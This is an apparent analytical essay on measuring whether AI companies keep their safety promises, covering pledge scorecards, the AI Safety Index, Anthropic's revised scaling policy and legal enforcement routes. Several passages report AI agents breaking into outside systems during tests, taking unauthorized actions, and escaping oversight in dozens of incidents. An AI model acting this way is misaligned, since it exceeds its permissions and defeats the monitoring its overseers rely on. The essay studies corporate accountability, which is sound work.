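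The main reason to count silence as failure is that it gives companies an incentive to disclose. The company usually knows the answer and the researcher does not. If silence is not penalized, a company can improve its score by hiding its failures. This company would score 18 out of 18 if it concealed the four contradictions. The rule is fairest where the company promised to publish the information, or where its competitors have published the same thing without harm. It also suits a customer or regulator who needs positive evidence before relying on the company.

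Leaving a promise out of the score when there is no public evidence about it is justified if the company promised to act but not to report on it, and has a good reason for secrecy. It also makes sense if the researchers may have missed the evidence, for example because it is in a language none of them reads.

Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit where they found no public evidence of compliance, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. They acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof. Their scores therefore measure how much of its compliance a company has documented, and OpenAI's five missing points do not mean that it broke five promises. Two of those points were for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, which it had promised to do. The other three, including the one for detecting insider threats,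 show only that the researchers found too little evidence.

Publishing separate counts of satisfied, contradicted and unknown promises is safer than publishing a single percentage. A company with 18 satisfied, 4 contradicted and 8 unknown would score 60%, as would one with 18 satisfied and 12 contradicted, though their records are very different. Researchers can also reduce the number of unknowns by asking the companies. *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the first seven signatories of the White House commitments in 2024, and six replied, though a reply is still the company's own account.

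Companies could make their promises easier to score by reporting on each commitment six months after making it, as Wang and colleagues recommend. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside what it has done about them, but note that the page does not prove Anthropic has met them.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

It seems easy to score whether a company has published a safety framework. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish one by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60%.

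*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed to publish a safety framework. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two must be IBM, which had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A lenient scorer could accept those two documents and report that 70% of signatories kept the promise. In June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework.

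The signatories also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risk below those thresholds. By METR's reading, nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this stricter test, 30% of the signatories complied, and some of the six have since weakened their promises to pause.

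### Grading the documents themselves

In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

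These percentages have a different meaning from those in the White House study. SaferAI checked whether each document contained what a good framework should, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it kept a third of its promises. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that in an earlier edition a company got 0% for a criterion its framework did not mention. Seven of the twelve got 0% for involving internal auditors, though they may have auditors they never wrote about. A company with a high score may also ignore its own framework. SaferAI lists this gap between documents and practice as a limitation, along with the subjectivity of its scoring.

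SaferAI also suggests that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. The comparison with the imaginary company partly rebuts this, since each of the stronger commitments had already been made by at least one competitor. The grades also go out of date. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic replaced the graded version in February 2026 and had issued three more versions by May.

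### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more, with 37 indicators in six areas. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, news reports, safety tests by other organizations and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

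| Company | Overall | Points (of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
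| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

"Existential safety" means a company's preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety.

The letter grades exaggerate small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points, so its drop from a C+ in the previous edition may reflect almost no change. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

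One of the index's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The experts called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy", in contrast to the public messages of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. They contrasted Elon Musk's support for California's SB 1047 with xAI's silence on most policy questions. They cited OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 and its connection to the political network Leading the Future. OpenAI has argued for national rules and says the company itself gave the network no money.

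Most of this evidence is about lobbying. It shows that leaders' speeches are a poor guide to what their companies tell legislators. The institute also calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to "actual safety practice", but a company can oppose a safety bill and still test its models carefully. To support this wider claim, the institute would need to check particular safety promises and whether the companies kept them.

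The institute acknowledges other weaknesses. It cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. It often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It has no good measure of safety culture, and it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights. The experts also disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. Some found too little to evaluate how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. All three companies got an F for governance and accountability.

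### Objections to the index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said when the index was released that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

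The institute's views also affect what earns credit. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company that opposes a ban is not necessarily less safe. But these are two of ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights they would make up about 3% of the overall score, too little to account for the difference in scores between Anthropic and xAI.

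Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. It said its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as the one on preventing customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

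The index may also treat Chinese companies unfairly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that self-governance and other norms it scored are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies rely less on voluntary rules because the state already regulates them. For 2026, the institute gave the experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each area. It is still fair to mark Z.ai down for not publishing a framework because, unlike DeepSeek and Alibaba, it promised one in Seoul.

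### Easy points

Scores can mislead even when every entry is correct, because easy promises often count as much as hard ones. All 16 White House signatories earned one point for describing what their models can do, which also helps advertise them, and another for joining a forum on AI safety standards. Only Anthropic showed that it had a program for detecting insider threats, and that also earned one point.

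The effect is easy to check, because Wang and colleagues published every score. Fewer than half the companies earned the point on 14 of the 30 indicators. The scores of the top six companies change a good deal if only those 14 count:

| Company | All 30 indicators | The 14 least often satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 79% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 79% |
| Google | 77% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 50% |
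| Amazon | 67% | 43% |
| Meta | 67% | 29% |

Google scores close to the leaders on the full list but far behind them on the harder one, where Amazon and Meta are also no longer level. An indicator can be rare because companies prefer secrecy rather than because the promise is hard to keep, so the second column is not the "true" score. But the ranking changes enough between the two columns to justify reading the individual entries.

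The ranking also depends on how the indicators are grouped. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators, and the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two. If each commitment counts equally, Microsoft (74%) overtakes Google (72%). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence handled this kind of problem well when it scored companies on 42 policies recommended by the British government. It published a spreadsheet in which readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed.

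### Writing to the rubric

Companies that know the questions can write documents to answer them. SaferAI tells each company how to improve on every criterion. A company with a low score could copy the best clauses from its competitors' frameworks and approach 54% without changing its safety tests. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He took this as a sign that they care, and it may be, but a company would also discuss the survey if it cared only about its grade.

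Writing to the rubric can still do some good. If a company publishes a whistleblowing policy to get a better grade, its employees can use that policy. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. A year later, Anthropic had too. But in 2026 the experts judged that four companies' treatment of whistleblowers did not match their policies. They could tell only because the institute had collected news reports and complaints as well as the policies.

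Scorers can make coaching less useful by checking a random sample of a company's answers against evidence the company does not control, such as interviews with former staff. They can also replace a few questions each year without warning. The 2026 index kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes it easier to follow a company over time but also lets the company prepare its answers.

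## Checking whether promises hold when they become costly

A company loses almost nothing by describing what a model can do, but it can lose customers by holding the model back. Keeping a promise to hold a model back is much better evidence of the company's priorities. It is therefore worth checking whether the company kept each important promise when doing so would hurt its business.

For each promise, the record should give the trigger, the date the company reached it, who decided that it had been reached, what the company did next, what it gave up by doing so, and whether it changed the promise's wording before or after reaching the trigger. The date of any change matters because a company that weakens a promise a week before a launch may have done so to make the product comply.

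A company can announce a pause that changes very little, so assessing an act of restraint also requires asking how long it lasted, whether the company kept training stronger models or using them internally, and whether it would have acted the same way without a promise.

| Case | Trigger | What the company did | Cost | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 pledge against AI weapons | Military contracts | Withdrew a bid in 2018; dropped the pledge in 2025 | A chance at a contract worth up to $10 billion | Over a year before a 2026 military agreement |
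| Anthropic's stricter safeguards, May 2025 | It could not rule out that a model would help make weapons | Switched them on | "Reasonable", by its own account | Narrowed eight days earlier |
| Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment | Models outgrowing their safeguards; Anthropic never declared this | Dropped the commitment in February 2026 | None | Before any declared trigger |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | The Pentagon asked it to remove them | Refused | Billions in revenue, by its own estimate | None |
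| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's hacking ability | Gave access only to selected organizations | Two months without general sales | No promise applied |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | It could not rule out a "critical" hacking ability | Slowed the release | A delay of at most a few months | OpenAI was rewriting the framework |
| Training pauses, summer 2026 | Models broke into real systems during tests | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, Anthropic for several | Lost training time | None known |
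| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Its own decision to raise its standards | Put off training its next model; paused general releases | At least six weeks | It added a trial 14-day waiting period |

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), packages of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It promised to stop scaling up its models, or to "delay the deployment" of new ones, if it could not meet the safety procedures for the level it was reaching.

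Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception to its pause commitment. Williams and Freund trace the exception's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic extended it to cases where rivals were nearing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pause commitment thus came to depend on what competitors did, although Anthropic stated this only in a footnote.

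By early 2026 Anthropic was close to one of its thresholds, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

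Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version replaced the researcher threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic also dropped the promised affirmative case, the ASL tiers above the current one and the pause commitment. It had planned to protect its models against theft by state-backed hackers once the models became capable enough. This protection now appears only among the measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

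Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. Staff can still report violations anonymously, and an outside party still checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report in which it estimates the overall danger from its models and explains its reasons for going ahead. The report must also cover unreleased models that Anthropic thinks pose significant extra risks. The Roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic calls public but nonbinding, and Anthropic will grade its own progress on them.

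None of the three later versions released by the end of May restored the pause commitment. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as any company is. Version 3.2 added an outside check by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

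### The dispute over version 3.0

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it gave three reasons for it. First, it had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, it said that no company could meet the highest requirements alone, citing the research organization RAND, which had judged the strictest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

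Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He is an Anthropic employee and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not neutral, but his defense was franker than the company's. He had helped design this kind of policy in 2023, before he joined, and he said a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He said the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards and to give regulators a model to copy. Anthropic's leaders now thought its models might, within two years, reach levels at which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without stopping development, possibly for years. He thought that if Anthropic stopped alone, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. His argument rests on a wider theory that careful companies should stay at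 the frontier of AI development.

Karnofsky also admitted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Critics thought this admission came far too late. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an older online exchange in which someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the commitment, but that it broke a promise and should expect the people who relied on it to trust the company less.

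Hubinger answered that he had meant only that the policy set clear conditions for a pause, not that Anthropic would never change them. His words can be read that way, and the policy did allow for revisions. But anyone told so firmly that the conditions were clear would have expected the company to pause when it met them. Assurances like these belong in the record too, because staff may have promised more than the policy contained.

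Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred the open change, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also point out that Anthropic could have made more binding promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for the goals on its Roadmap.

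Anthropic never declared that it had reached the point where it had to pause, so it did not break its written commitment by going ahead. For the same reason, nobody can know whether it would have paused. The timing still counts against Anthropic, because it dropped the researcher threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models were below that threshold. A promise gives the public little protection if a company withdraws it when it may soon have to keep it. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic can rewrite its framework.

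### OpenAI's exception and Google's weapons pledge

OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public acknowledgment makes the clause easier to check, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the other conditions. Between April 2025 and February 2026, a single rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards could have given both OpenAI and Anthropic grounds for lowering theirs.

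In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon program that analyzed drone footage. Google then promised in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. It also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract, so the pledge may not have been the only reason.

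In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead AI development in a time of global competition, and that Google would continue to respect international law and human rights. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the US Defense Department announced in May 2026 that Google and seven other companies would put their AI on its classified networks. Google had deleted the list more than a year earlier, so it did not break a pledge then in force. The agreement might not have broken the old pledge either, since a general-purpose model on a military network is not necessarily a weapon.

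### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It could no longer make a good case that there was little risk of the model helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The safeguards did not stop Anthropic from training stronger models, and they are still in force.

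The best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did comes from its safeguards against misuse. The company says it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with the policy, and Karnofsky believes it would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something like the policy. Both have an interest in saying so, but the requirement came first, which fits their account.

However, eight days before the launch, Anthropic took sophisticated insiders off the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. A strict scorer would record that it kept the promise after making part of it easier to keep. Anthropic had made a similar but smaller change in 2024, when it reported finishing a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline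 and extended the deadline to six months. It said the extra days had produced better tests.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic won a Defense Department contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model that the government authorized for its classified networks. The company prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the department asked Anthropic to remove both restrictions, arguing that the military should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

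After Anthropic refused, the president directed federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation governments had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued and said the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Fudan University's analysis treats the two restrictions as part of a brand. They may also be branding, and a company suing over its losses has a reason to estimate them high. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in late May, so the dispute did not ruin it. But its leaders could not have known this in February, and the losses they expected when they refused are better evidence of their priorities than what the company actually lost.

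The promise clearly caused the refusal, since the whole dispute was about whether to keep it. The refusal came only three days after Anthropic published version 3.0, so within a week the company gave up one promise that it thought would become ruinous and kept another at great expense. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose money to restrict how customers use its models, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would delay building a model.

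### Mythos and the models kept inside

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. It said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws that attackers could have exploited in major operating systems and browsers. It gave about 40 organizations access so they could repair their software, and by June 2 it had expanded the group to about 150. A week later, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

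The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Hacking had never been a formal risk category in the policy, and Anthropic had removed the remaining references to cyber operations in February. The restriction therefore shows that a company can hold a model back without a written commitment to do so. It also gave Anthropic publicity and brought its model to some of the world's largest companies, so it was not purely a sacrifice.

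Meanwhile, by August Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased system, Model 2, "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and never intends to release. If so, keeping Model 2 internal was ordinary practice and should not count as restraint.

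By November, staff had become worried about the gap between internal and public models. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The sources may not be typical of the companies' thousands of employees. Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, because a company that uses its best models to build the next ones can speed up development without releasing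 anything.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The pause covered some of the training and lasted two weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

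In August OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The written threshold therefore probably affected the decision, and Altman presented it that way, writing that "we always said we would take action". But Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which it said dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. By early December the public could use a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. To check whether OpenAI kept its promise, an outsider should compare Astra's safeguards at launch with the framework in force in August, not with the rewritten one.

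Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic disclosed the pause only at the end of August. Earlier in August, it had published a Risk Report that raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and argued that, with its safeguards, it did not need to pause its most capable models. Both statements can be true if the pause was partial, but anyone following the news in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic had not.

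Both training pauses came after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan they were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", since a company that slows down voluntarily can also speed up whenever it chooses.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its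 next AI model*). It had paused the general release of new advanced models as well (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Amodei and Lifland judged the delay by different measures. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or slightly more, since Anthropic's research would continue. Both claims could be true, because a company can lose six weeks against its rivals without slowing AI progress worldwide by much. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer pause, and its estimate comes from a model of a process that nobody has observed.

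Lifland expected more from another measure in the announcement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. Lifland estimated that keeping this up as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, so the first thing to check is whether the company still observes it when a competitor launches a model.

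ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the delay. They may have risen for other reasons, including unconfirmed rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, because the delay coincided with this rise, it is weaker evidence of sacrifice than Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

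Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have used the chips to pretrain a new model in November. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the pause was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have reached the point in its normal cycle when it refines models it has already pretrained. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators whom Anthropic has given employee-like access could settle the question by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with how the company used its chips afterwards. They could also establish whether this pause is the delay of over a month that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, so that nobody counts it twice.

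No published promise required the delay, but Anthropic's reasoning closely resembled the commitment it had dropped in February. It delayed training because the next model needed better safeguards. This supports Karnofsky's view that the company can pause without having promised to, although this pause lasted weeks and the old policy might have required years. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. After the announcement, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) still judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not.

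*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also contains a new promise. Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Outsiders cannot observe that, so if the company never stops, it can always say that its leaders never changed their minds.

### How a promise can change conduct

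A promise can affect a company long before the conditions that trigger it are met. For example, making Claude harder to misuse needed work from many teams with other priorities, including those running the servers and those dealing with customers annoyed by wrongly blocked requests. Karnofsky says the policy gave these teams a common goal and an official who could keep asking about it. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

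Staff expectations can have a similar effect. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. People who join for that reason are likely to object if the company drops the practice. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused in August. A company that fears losing researchers may keep a promise even if its leaders no longer believe in it.

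In *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that critics are too quick to treat every gap between words and practice as hypocrisy. They see announcing an ideal as itself an action, because it gives employees and campaigners a standard to quote back at managers, and managers may start to believe what they have said. If companies could speak only of what they had already achieved, they would probably aim lower.

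The argument is theoretical, and it depends on people being able to complain about the gap between what a company says and what it does, and get an answer. Anthropic's Roadmap is a fair test of the argument because its goals are intended as aspirations. The company reported in April that it had met two of them, which were to launch ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report. It could meet the first simply by starting the projects. The goal it completed in October, which concerned finding ways around its own safeguards, was harder.

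Firm promises can distort conduct too. Anthropic argued that its old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because the consequences would have been so burdensome. If so, the pause commitment may have made the company's risk assessments less honest, which is a serious drawback in a safety policy. The same pressure can arise wherever the people who decide whether a promise has been triggered also bear the consequences, and an outside judge would reduce it without weakening the promise. An employee can test whether a policy has any force by asking managers to name a decision that it changed, then asking the people who lost that argument whether they agree.

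## Checking which statements the law can enforce

A company does not choose the courts and regulators that judge it, but they can act on only some of its statements. A voluntary statement can gain legal force if it misleads customers or investors, or if a statute requires the company to follow its published policy. A company can also bind itself through its legal charter or an agreement with a government.

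| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | Usually an order for a first offense, and fines for breaking the order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | A claim likely to deceive the public, or another unlawful or unfair practice | Court orders and repayment; up to $2,500 per violation if a prosecutor sues |
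| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A misleading statement that matters to investors, and often intent or recklessness | Damages or fines |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general | Breach of a duty in the law, including the duty to follow one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The attorney general | Failure to publish or report, or a false statement | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
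| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Breach of the rules for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit | Usually a court order |

### Claims to customers

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and consumers cannot sue under the federal law. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

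The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a senior official describing an industry-wide search for dangers to consumers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR. On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the demands, who said the agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC could use these documents to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time.

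In the latest reported step, on October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, adds that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the agency did not name them. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. It had also warned investors that it would probably keep receiving more than its share of government scrutiny. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so outsiders do not know which statements the agency is examining. The investigation is weak evidence against either company, because a demand for documents is not an accusation and the administration had already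 clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models.

State attorneys general have gone further and sued OpenAI, starting with Florida on June 1. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has denied cutting corners on those tests. By mid-October, at least eight more states had sued. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. "Adequate" is a matter of judgment, so the states will have a stronger case if they can show that OpenAI described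 a particular test or protection falsely.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the break-in at Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has identified, and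 that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

A claim of constant oversight describes present practice, so dated records could prove it false. OpenAI could answer that it did monitor the agents but the monitoring failed, which would make the claim less clearly deceptive. Internal policies have exact wording, so a breach may be easier to prove. But breaking an internal rule misleads the public only if OpenAI had told the public that it followed the rule.

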